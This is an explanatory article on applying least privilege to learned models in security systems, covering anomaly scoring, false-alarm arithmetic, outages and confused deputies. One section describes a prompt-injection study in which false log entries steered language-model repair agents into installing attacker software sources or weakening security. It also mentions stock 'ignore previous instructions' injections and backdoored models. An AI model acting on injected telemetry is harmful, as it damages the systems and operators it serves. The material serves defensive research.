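# Limiting the data and actions available to learned models in security systems

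## What does least privilege mean for a learned model in a security system?

Least privilege is the design rule in computer security that each program or user gets only the access its task requires. A payroll program, for instance, can read salaries but cannot open anyone's email. Engineers have applied the rule to ordinary software for half a century. Security systems now also contain learned components, such as anomaly detectors, malware classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from steps a programmer wrote. For a learned component, least privilege means that the model should receive only the data, evaluate only the events and trigger only the actions that its task requires.

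These components sit at different points between an event on a computer and someone's response to it. Following one login shows where they are.

### From a login to a response

A Windows computer writes a record when someone logs on. Microsoft's documentation page for this type of record, *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, includes a sample in which the Administrator account logs on to a machine called WIN-GG82ULGC9GO at 00:24 UTC on 12 November 2015. The logon type is 2, which means that the person logged on at the computer itself, not over the network. Other fields give the source address, the program that requested the logon, the authentication method and a session number that investigators can use to match the login with later records. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as a login, a process start or a network connection. Telemetry is the stream of events and measurements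 that a security system collects.

Two kinds of system collect most of the data. One is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual machines. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House budget office memorandum, defined EDR as combining continuous monitoring and collection of data from laptops, phones and servers with rules-based automated response and analysis. The data can be personal. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a list by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and its partners, includes among useful EDR records the commands a user recently ran, the files they downloaded and the web addresses they typed.

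A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from machines, firewalls and applications into one place and compares them with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes. Both guides advise against sending it every log in the company. Doing so makes good rules harder to write and tends to overwhelm its users with false alarms.

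*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) specifies a detector for logins to online business software, and its arithmetic applies equally to the Windows example. The system keeps a baseline for each user, by default the last 14 days, and turns each new login into a list of numbers. Some measure novelty (such as whether the user has used this device before), some show how the user compares with colleagues in the same role, and some measure rarity. The rarity of a value is −log((n + 1)/(N + K)), where n is how often the value occurs in the user's baseline, N is the user's total number of events and K is the number of possible values. Suppose the machine is in a London office and the Administrator account logged on 200 times in the past 14 days, 40 of them between nine and ten in the morning and none between midnight and one. With 24 possible hours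 and natural logarithms, a nine o'clock login has a rarity of about 1.7 and the midnight login has a rarity of about 5.4.

An isolation forest, one of the models that Ghantasala and colleagues propose, then combines the numbers into a single score. It builds many random trees, each of which keeps splitting a sample of events at random values until every event is on its own. Unusual events are isolated after few splits. The score is 2 to the power −h/c, where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the event and c is the typical number for a sample of that size. An event that needs the typical number of splits scores 0.5, and one that needs a quarter of that number scores about 0.84.

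Someone must still decide which scores should trigger an alert. Ghantasala and colleagues set the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can review. For example, if the team can handle 50 alerts a day and the system scores 100,000 logins a day, the threshold would be the 99.95th percentile. An alert therefore means that the login was among the most unusual that day, not that it was probably an attack. On a day with no attacks, the team would still get roughly 50 alerts.

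The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. An analyst has to find out whether the midnight visitor was an intruder or a colleague finishing an upgrade. If it was an intruder, the analyst can respond by hand or start a prepared "playbook" on a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. Playbooks can quarantine a machine, block network traffic or revoke an account's credentials. They can also run without an analyst. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may then treat regular behaviour as an incident and cut off the users involved.

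Three rates describe how well a detector does this job. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious. A detector that flags 8 of 10 malicious events and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a detection rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 2% and a precision of 8 in 28, or 29%. Precision affects analysts most directly, because they have to work through the flagged events.

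A complete design does not guarantee accurate detection. Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their design on authentication data from Los Alamos that included real attacks by a red team, a group that plays the intruder. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack login would receive a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The result was 0.73 for their detector and 0.76 for simple baseline methods, and they do not claim that their detector finds attacks better than existing systems.

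### Four kinds of learned component

The model that scored the midnight login is an anomaly detector. It learns what is normal without examples of attacks, and it outputs a number.

A classifier assigns its input to a category, and it needs labelled examples to learn from. Malware classifiers, for example, sort files into malicious and harmless. Ghantasala and colleagues use a classifier alongside their anomaly detector. Experts review the outliers and write rules that tag them as brute force, credential checking (trying out compromised passwords), reconnaissance, slow and stealthy access, or misconfiguration. The classifier then learns from the tagged events to label similar ones.

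A language-model analyst does some of the reading that SOC staff would otherwise do. It takes an alert with the surrounding records and produces text, such as a summary of the incident or a recommendation. A response agent also runs on a language model, but its output includes actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as models that work on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. In a SOC, the tools might search the logs, look up an address, disable an account or isolate a machine.

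One weakness specific to language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data that a model reads in order to change what the model does. The attacker does not need access to the model. For example, login records often contain text from the connecting device, such as the name and version of its browser, and a language model that reads the records also reads that text.

### The principle of 1975

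The principle of least privilege comes from a time when many people shared one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Their main reason for least privilege was to limit the harm a program can do when it goes wrong. They added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer ways for those programs to interact badly, and fewer programs to inspect when somebody misuses a privilege. They gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example of the same idea outside computing. An airline example earlier in the paper, in the section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, shows how finely privileges can be divided. A reservation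 agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might well keep that list from reservation agents so that when the police ask for it, the request reaches a manager at the right level.

Two related principles, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation, make least privilege workable. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because a user who is wrongly denied access complains at once, while wrongly granted access may go unnoticed. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, without relying on the result of an earlier check that may be out of date.

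### Detection scope, read access and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished permission to read from permission to write. A learned component in a security system needs a similar distinction between read access and authority, and it also needs a defined detection scope. Its read access covers the records and fields it can read, whether or not it evaluates them. Its authority covers the actions its output can cause, from raising an alert to isolating a machine. Its detection scope covers the events it evaluates and the kinds of attack it is meant to find.

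Designers can restrict a model's detection scope, its read access, or the actions it can take without restricting the other two. Suppose a company buys a model to catch stolen administrator passwords. The company could limit detection to administrator logins but still give the model the full telemetry, including typed web addresses, and let it disable any account. It could instead limit read access to four fields per event (account, hour, machine, and outcome) but let the model judge every event on the network and disable any account that looks odd. Or it could let the model read and judge everything but send its output only to the analysts' queue. This last arrangement prevents the model from locking employees out of their accounts, but it doesn't improve their privacy. A vendor who describes a product as "restricted" could mean any of the three.

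Real designs can limit detection scope, read access and authority to different degrees. The framework of Ghantasala and colleagues has a fairly narrow detection scope, covering threats that show up in authentication and the activity right after it. Its read access is broader and includes what users do once they are logged in and operations on the underlying network. It has this access because a device that signs in to one service and then tries several others may be probing for weaknesses, and login records alone may not show the whole pattern. Its authority has two thresholds, a lower one that sends an event to a person for review and a higher one that permits automatic action, but only for kinds of threat where the action does not restrict anyone's access.

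Unlike the other two, detection scope is hardly a privilege in the 1975 sense, because judging more events does not in itself give a model access to anything. It still belongs with them because each additional event is another chance for the model to be wrong, and those errors can affect any action the model has the authority to take.

The read access a model needs also changes over time, unlike that of most ordinary programs. A model needs its training data while it trains and may never need it again. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning and suggested, under least privilege, that a system could lose access to its training data once training ends.

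### Why the principle is harder to apply to a learned component

An engineer can work out which privileges an ordinary program needs by looking at what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, whose developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list. A reviewer can analyse the code to see whether the app needs those permissions for its stated purpose.

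Reading a trained model's code reveals very little about its behaviour. Papernot pointed out that most models run nearly every line of their code on every input, so line coverage, the usual check on software testing, measures almost nothing about how much of the model's learned behaviour anyone has examined. He stated the goal informally as a model that solves its task and only that task, but in 2018 nobody knew how to turn this into a precise specification. The set of valid inputs was also unclear, because people often use machine learning precisely when they cannot define that set themselves.

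A classifier also outputs a label for inputs it was never meant to handle. Papernot imagined an insurer's model that sorts patients into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of someone who is only short-sighted, it still assigns one of those three labels. Designers can add a reject option, which lets the model return no label, but this works unevenly. When Ghantasala and colleagues left one category of synthetic attack at a time out of training, their reject option caught most of the attacks in one omitted category but few in the others.

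Least privilege requires limiting a model to the minimum access it needs before the work starts, but designers find that minimum partly by doing the work. The designer of a payroll program knows beforehand that it needs salaries, while the designer of a login detector may not know whether browser versions help until a model has trained with and without them. Some useful signals are ones that few people would think to request. For example, Ghantasala and colleagues keep a missing browser field as a value in its own right because its absence can be informative. Formal definitions of least-privilege learning are attempts to specify the minimum.

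How hard it is to specify least privilege depends on the component. An anomaly detector outputs a number and a classifier outputs a label, so their authority is whatever the surrounding software does with the result, and an engineer can write that down in full. Their read access is harder to specify. For a response agent, both are hard to specify because the agent chooses each step based on what it found in the last one. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer's assistant. To comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, it needs to open only that page and write in one box. If it is then told to summarise the issue, it no longer needs to write anything, so the right set of privileges changes with the instruction. The problem is harder for a SOC agent told to find out why the Administrator account logged on at midnight, because the records it needs depend on what the first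 records contain, and an intruder may have written part of those.

Blocking all new instructions that arrive in data would also interfere with legitimate work. Agents learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent that reads that one issue depends on another may reasonably read the second. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents are poorly equipped to identify the source.

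Training a model to stay within its limits makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That rate might be tolerable for a component that faces only accidents, but an attacker can keep searching for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. For firm limits, they therefore look to an enforcement layer, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each request and allows or refuses it.

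## Why should limiting a model's reach reduce harm?

The harm a model does is the product of how often it goes wrong and how much damage each error does. An enforcement layer reduces the damage per error by limiting what the model can reach. It doesn't make the model more accurate, as better training can, but it works even when nobody knows the error rate.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and a response agent that makes 5,000 decisions a day. One decision in 10,000 wrongly takes healthy machines out of service, which happens once every two days on average. If each wrong action hits all 10,000 machines, the expected loss is 5,000 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 5,000 machine outages a day. If the enforcement layer refuses any action that touches more than five machines, the expected loss falls to at most 2.5 outages a day.

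The cap cuts the loss by a factor of 2,000 whatever the error rate is. If the true rate were one in 100, the loss would be 500,000 without the cap and 250 with it.

To get the same reduction from a better model, the company would need an error rate of one in 20 million, which would be hard to confirm. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in n takes about 3n decisions without an error. Here that means 60 million decisions, or about 33 years of work for this agent. But an engineer can check the cap by requesting an action on six machines and seeing whether the layer refuses it.

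The example assumes that every wrong action affects as many machines as it can, so 5,000 is closer to a maximum than a forecast. It also treats all machines as equal, although losing the five servers that handle everyone's logins is much worse than losing five laptops.

An average also doesn't show how bad a single day could be. If a fault made all 5,000 decisions wrong on the same day, a cap of five machines per action would still allow 25,000 outages, enough to hit every machine in the company twice. A second cap on the daily total, such as 50 machines, would prevent that.

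Limits on detection scope and read access affect other parts of the calculation. A narrower detection scope reduces the number of decisions below the example's 5,000 a day. Narrower read access reduces what a leak can expose, and can also lower the error rate if it removes text that an attacker could use to steer the model.

### Three causes of failure

How much a figure like "one in 10,000" is worth depends on why the model fails.

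Ordinary errors happen without an attacker, such as when the model misreads an unusual but harmless login or picks the wrong repair. A company can estimate how often they happen from past decisions, as long as conditions stay roughly the same.

With manipulated input, an attacker chooses what the model sees, so the error rate on a normal day says little.

A compromised or badly trained model is faulty before it makes its first decision. Its training data may have contained wrong labels, or someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model can pass every test that lacks the trigger, so its measured error rate may be very low.

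A cap on authority applies in all three cases, and the company doesn't have to know which one it is facing.

### What wide authority does with an ordinary error

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update, number 5958, to the file its software used to recognise viruses. The update made the software misidentify svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus called w32/wecorl.a. Newton (2010), in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, relayed Microsoft's alert that the software quarantined the file and that affected machines shut down, lost their network connection or crashed to a blue screen, with some restarting repeatedly. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, from the American government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, describes the false detections as a problem on Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

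The recognition error involved only one file. It caused outages because the software was allowed to remove that file, which Windows needs to run, and because every machine with automatic updates could receive the same error. McAfee soon released a corrected version, but machines that had lost their network connection couldn't download it.

A cap of five machines per action would not have helped here, since each copy of the software acted only on its own machine. McAfee could have limited the harm by barring its software from quarantining a short list of core Windows files without a person's approval, or by sending the new version to a small group of machines first and waiting to see whether they kept running.

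The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger outage on 19 July 2024, when a faulty configuration update, rather than a mistaken virus detection, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Part of CrowdStrike's software ran in the core of the operating system, where a fault in one program can crash the whole machine, and the update went out widely before anyone caught the error.

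In both outages, an error that might have disabled a few machines disabled a great many, because the software had the authority to disable any machine it ran on and the same fault reached all of them. Neither outage came from a learned model's decision, but a learned model with that much authority would expose a company to the same kind of loss, and its errors would be harder to predict.

### How false telemetry reached repair agents

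Evidence on manipulated input comes from the neighbouring field of AIOps (AI for IT operations), in which some companies use language-model agents to find and repair faults in their computer systems. Much like a response agent in a SOC, these agents start when an alert arrives, read telemetry to find the cause, and propose or carry out a repair. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether an outsider could control what such agents do.

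In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, an outside attacker with no account on the target system and no knowledge of the agent reached it through the error log. When a request to a website fails, the site often records part of what the visitor sent, such as the address of a page that doesn't exist. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, maps a site's public pages and then sends many faulty requests, each carrying a message in the places that the site might record. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records that contained the message. The errors also started the agent, because more than 100 failed requests within a minute raised an alert in the test systems that triggered it.

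The message gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair. It did not tell the agent to abandon its task. In one traced run, the agent looked at several performance measurements, opened the web server's logs at the fifth step, and accepted the explanation it found there. It then added the server's real version number, which the attacker's message had not included. This made the diagnosis look better researched than it was, which could make a human reviewer more likely to approve it.

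Pasquini and colleagues tried to bring about three harmful repairs:

- adding a source of software that the attacker controls, so that the attacker can install any code
- replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes
- weakening a security setting, for example by moving health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections

The researchers ran every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and the three repairs five times, for 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the repair the attacker intended, whether or not anyone carried it out. A separate language model judged each trial, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The average success rate was 90%.

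The attack's success rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on a hotel booking system. On the booking system, the attacker's text could reach only records of web addresses, and their encoding garbled it. The older model, GPT-4o, accepted the attacker's repair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 84%. Both models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, so these percentages may not hold for current agents. The attack also worked when the agent started on a schedule, with no alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 trials against the most resistant combination of agent and model.

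A comparison with cruder attacks is the most useful result for the argument about error rates. The researchers took ten stock prompt injections, of the kind that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, and delivered them in the same way to one of the agents on the social network. None worked, and in slightly more than half of the attempts the agent recognised the records as malicious and suggested countermeasures. A company that had tested its agent only with stock phrases would have measured a failure rate of zero, although agents on the same application failed in 97% of trials with the tailored messages.

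Filters trained to spot prompt injection did little better at detecting attacks. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every tailored message, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15% of them. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

### How well the sanitiser worked

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which limits what the agent can read. Before the agent goes into service, the defender attacks the system with a harmless marker in place of the false message, then searches the telemetry for the marker. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears. AIOpsShield builds templates from these fields and, once the agent is running, uses them to replace each field's contents with a neutral label, such as "User#12".

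The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused fifty errors, but it can't read what the visitor wrote. Human operators keep the original records.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for an online shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The defence also had little effect on the agent's performance. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks with no attacker present, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

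In the baseline runs, with honest telemetry and no sanitiser, the agent still failed half the time. A failed run isn't necessarily harmful, since the agent may only have missed the cause of a fault, but an agent that fails this often is a poor candidate for wide authority.

AIOpsShield's perfect score against attacks warrants some caution, because the defence found the fields to clean with the same crawling and request-sending tools that the attack used, and so had already searched the routes the attack then took. An attacker who found a route the setup missed could still reach the agent. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because defenders can inspect their own source code. They acknowledge that some telemetry may be too unstructured for templates, and that the sanitiser can't stop an attacker who corrupts another source, such as one of the agent's tools.

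Limiting an agent's data may also hinder it more in security work than it did in the 12 tasks. Those tasks involved two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and an agent can investigate both without reading what visitors typed. In a SOC, the text that an outsider sent is often the evidence, because an analyst has to read a request to tell whether it was an attempted break-in. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer to AI tools in SOCs, but they left the testing to later research.

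With a limit on authority, the enforcement layer could refuse to add new software sources, and the attacker couldn't use the agent to add one, however convincing the message was. The rollback to an older version is harder to forbid, because engineers sometimes have good reasons to undo an update.

### The confused deputy

The outsider had no permission to run commands, so the attack worked by getting the repair agents to use theirs for the outsider's purpose. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

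Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The customer didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

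Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe later, when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to provide a capability for the output file, not just its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have one for that file.

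The same design would narrow a response agent's authority. An alert about one web server could come with permission to act only on that server and only during the incident. This wouldn't protect the agent as fully as it protected the compiler. Hardy's customer needed access to a file unrelated to the job, but an attacker who writes false telemetry about a web server may want the agent to damage that same server, in which case capabilities would only keep the damage from spreading beyond it.

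The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 may also have involved a confused deputy. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's finding that the attackers took over an engineer's computer through a sham job interview. On 20 October, they used an internal AI tool from that computer to compromise two colleagues' machines, one of which held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

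If the tool could reach machines that the first engineer could not, whoever was using that engineer's computer could reach them too. Published reports identify the machines the attackers reached through the tool but don't list its permissions, so outsiders can't tell how much a narrower tool would have prevented. The deployment permission was also a problem. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, called it too broad and noted that every step except using the tool could be done without an AI model.

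### Do limits just move the trust somewhere else?

One objection is that a limit is only as reliable as the code that enforces it, so the company has shifted its trust from the model to that code.

Hardy's paper gives this objection some support. Tymshare's rules for deciding whether a program could open a file kept growing. Each new clause that allowed more access created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last version Hardy recorded contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. An enforcement layer with rules meant to cover every step of an investigation in advance could end up the same way. Pasquini and colleagues likewise doubt that defences built on fixed policies will adapt easily to incident response, because the work is so open-ended.

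Moving trust from the model to the layer that enforces its limits is still worthwhile when the rule is short. To enforce a cap of five machines, the layer has to count the machines in a request and compare the total with five. An engineer can read that code in a few minutes, and persuasive text in a log has no effect on it.

The layer can reduce harm from ordinary error even if it is imperfect. Suppose it fails to stop one over-wide action in 100. In the earlier example, the expected loss would be 0.5 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000), or about 52 machine outages a day. That is about 21 times the loss with a perfect layer, but the loss with no layer would be about 95 times higher still.

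This calculation assumes that the layer's gaps and the model's errors coincide only by chance. An attacker who finds a gap will use it every time, and each wrong action can then affect 10,000 machines again. So when attackers are involved, the objection holds for any layer too complicated to check. It also holds if the agent has credentials that let it bypass the layer. The layer is also software that may run across a whole company, so its updates need the same gradual release that would have contained the McAfee error.

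### A limited model can still do harm by staying silent

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model limited to raising alerts can still fail to raise one. Restricting the model's actions doesn't limit the resulting damage, because the intruder does that damage with their own access. For example, someone who has planted a backdoor in a malware classifier may only want it to label a certain file harmless.

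Suppose the company with 10,000 machines faces one serious intrusion a year, the agent misses one in five, and each missed intrusion causes 5,000 machine outages. Missed intrusions would then cause an average of 0.2 × 5,000 / 365, or about 2.7 outages a day, slightly more than the 2.5 a day from wrong actions under the five-machine cap.

On these numbers, the cap is clearly worth having, since it prevents nearly 5,000 outages a day. Tightening it further might not be worthwhile, because forbidding the agent to act at all would prevent at most another 2.5 a day. If the ban also doubled the share of intrusions that nobody contained in time, it would add 2.7 a day, leaving the company slightly worse off.

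A responder that has to wait for approval before every step could also lose a great deal while it waits. In the Binance theft, five wallets sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers in four minutes, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, which slowed its response, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

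Companies can reduce the harm from missed attacks without giving the model more power over machines. They can keep fixed detection rules running beside the model, so that an attack it misses may still set off an alert. They can also treat closing an alert as an action that requires authorization, because a model that can close alerts without review can keep analysts from ever seeing an intrusion. A model that only sorts the analysts' queue can still delay the discovery by putting the alert at the bottom.

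## Why does flagging everything unusual produce so many false alarms?

Broad anomaly detection learns what is normal across all activity and flags any departure from it. It produces many false alarms because attacks are very rare and harmless oddities are common. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand raises about a thousand false alarms a day if it processes a million events a day.

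### Profile, score, threshold

Denning (1987) set out the method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She assumed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer has to use it abnormally. For instance, a thief with a stolen password may log in at a different hour or from a different place than the account's owner. Her proposed system keeps a profile of normal behaviour, compares new activity with it, and reports large departures.

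One of her tests flags any measurement more than d standard deviations from its average. Suppose an employee downloads 200 megabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With d set to 4, the system flags any day above 400 megabytes.

The share of normal measurements that fall more than d standard deviations from the average depends on the shape of the data. Denning cited Chebyshev's inequality, which caps that share at 1/d² whatever the shape, or 6.25% when d is 4. If the data follows a bell curve, the share is only about 0.006%. Over a million measurements, the cap allows up to 62,500 false alarms, while a bell curve would produce about 63. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) points out that real activity is often far from any standard curve. A designer who picks d therefore still doesn't know the false positive rate.

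Denning developed the model at SRI, a research institute. The statistical component of NIDES, a later SRI system, kept separate profiles for users, groups, remote machines and the whole computer, and adjusted them as behaviour changed.

Current detectors follow the same steps, often with a neural network in place of the average. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes detectors that use a provenance graph, a map of how programs, files and network connections on a computer act on one another. Its lightweight detector, Velox, turns the names of two connected items, such as a web server and its settings file, into lists of numbers. A small neural network then predicts the type of system call between the two items, which is the program's request to the operating system, such as to read or write.

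The worse the prediction, the higher the anomaly score. A common formula is −log p, similar to the rarity score for logins, but here p is the probability that the network gave to the call that occurred. A read that the network gave a 99.9% probability scores 0.001, and a write that it gave a 0.1% probability scores 6.9.

Low probability alone doesn't make an event unusual. If a company's staff visit 10,000 websites equally often, every visit has a probability of one in 10,000, and a detector that scores by rarity gives them all the same high score. Zohrevand and Glässer describe a corrected score, −log₂ of the probability of seeing an event at least as unlikely as this one. Every visit in the example scores 0 under this correction. A threshold of 10 on the corrected score flags at most one event in 1,024, or about 977 in a million.

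Orthrus, a heavier detector from the same research group as Velox, sets its threshold at the highest score in a separate sample of normal activity. If that sample held a million events and the next million came from the same mix of behaviour, you would expect only about one to score higher. In practice the mix changes as staff install new programs and administrators move servers, and such changes can push harmless events over the threshold.

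### The arithmetic of rare attacks

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed why a seemingly tiny false positive rate can still be far too high. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it detects occurs.

Let I mean that an event is malicious and A mean that the detector flags it. The share of all events that are both malicious and flagged is P(I) × P(A|I), where P(A|I) is the detection rate. The share that are harmless and flagged is P(not I) × P(A|not I), where P(A|not I) is the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both, which is Bayes' rule:

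P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 18 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 18 in 1,018, or 1.8%. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes about 170 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

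The odds that a flagged event is malicious are 900 times the odds for an event picked at random (90% divided by 0.1%). But the odds for a random event are about 1 to 50,000, so the odds for a flagged event are still only about 1 to 56.

Changing the two rates affects precision very differently:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
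| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Each tenfold cut in the false positive rate makes a large difference, while even perfect detection barely helps, so Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor. His requirement of about one false alarm per 100,000 events assumed a small site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day, and two intrusions that each touched ten records. It also assumed a single security officer, probably with other duties. There were no experiments on how such a person copes with false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

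The lower detection rate in the last row of the table matters less than it may seem, because an analyst may need only one good lead per intrusion. If an intrusion leaves ten records and the detector has an independent 50% chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because records of the same intrusion tend to resemble one another and so the chances are not independent. Bilot and Pasquier argue on similar grounds that a practical detector should keep false positives low as long as it catches every attack, without trying to flag every item the attack affected.

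Axelsson compared his requirement with the few published test results. In one study, the two anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Two methods that other researchers had trained on the system calls of nine privileged programs came close to meeting the requirement, but he warned that those results relied on one way of selecting data.

The calculation also depends on the number of attacks. If 200 of the million events were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of 15%. But Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) noted in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* that there were still no historical statistics on how often attacks occur in real networks. Axelsson doubted that attacks would become a larger share of records over time, because faster computers produce more records and he saw no reason for intrusions to grow as quickly.

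### Sommer and Paxson's diagnosis

Rare attacks cause trouble for any detector. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why anomaly detection in particular was so uncommon in working networks when machine learning had done well at tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam. They gave five reasons and advised researchers to narrow what a detector looks for.

One reason is that learning algorithms are better at finding things similar to their training examples than at finding things that are new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns from normal activity alone and treats everything else as suspicious, which works only if its examples cover everything normal. Newer designs have eased this problem by giving the network a task that suits it, such as predicting the next system call in Velox. But a bad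 prediction may mean only that a harmless program is new to the network. Rimmer and colleagues concluded that designers should assume no model can describe all harmless behaviour, which makes some false alarms unavoidable.

Errors also have worse consequences in security than in most areas where machine learning has succeeded. A shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack may do serious damage. Later work has eased this problem mostly by processing alerts after a detector has raised them. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined alerts from a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks in the evaluation with only two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. This is the strongest evidence here that a SOC can avoid large numbers of false alarms. However, the model worked on alerts that other tools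 had already produced, so the result doesn't show that one detector could judge raw events as precisely.

The most direct reason is that abnormal activity is not necessarily an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this difference a semantic gap. An anomaly detector can report that a server sent ten times its usual traffic, but an analyst needs to know whether someone was stealing data or running a backup. Zohrevand and Glässer make the same distinction, defining malicious events as anomalies that adversaries cause in order to disrupt or harm a system.

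Attacks are also not always unusual. Rimmer and colleagues report that scanning, in which an outsider probes many machines for openings, has become so common that it makes up a large part of background traffic. They also cite an analysis by Iglesias and colleagues in which attack traffic was on average further from the rest than harmless traffic was, but the two overlapped so heavily that no threshold could cleanly separate them. This mismatch between unusual and malicious traffic is the part of the diagnosis that has held up best, and Rimmer and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that an anomaly in network traffic is most probably a false alarm.

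Sommer and Paxson's fourth reason was that network traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods. Designers have since tried to handle this variation by retraining their models on recent data. Retraining can reduce false alarms after a harmless change, but a patient attacker can exploit it. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who feeds a detector slightly unusual data, always within the range it accepts, until its threshold has moved far enough to let the real attack through. Retraining data from a live network may also contain attacks, unless someone removes them first. According to Rimmer and colleagues, as of 2022 researchers had not thoroughly tested how well retraining works on live network traffic.

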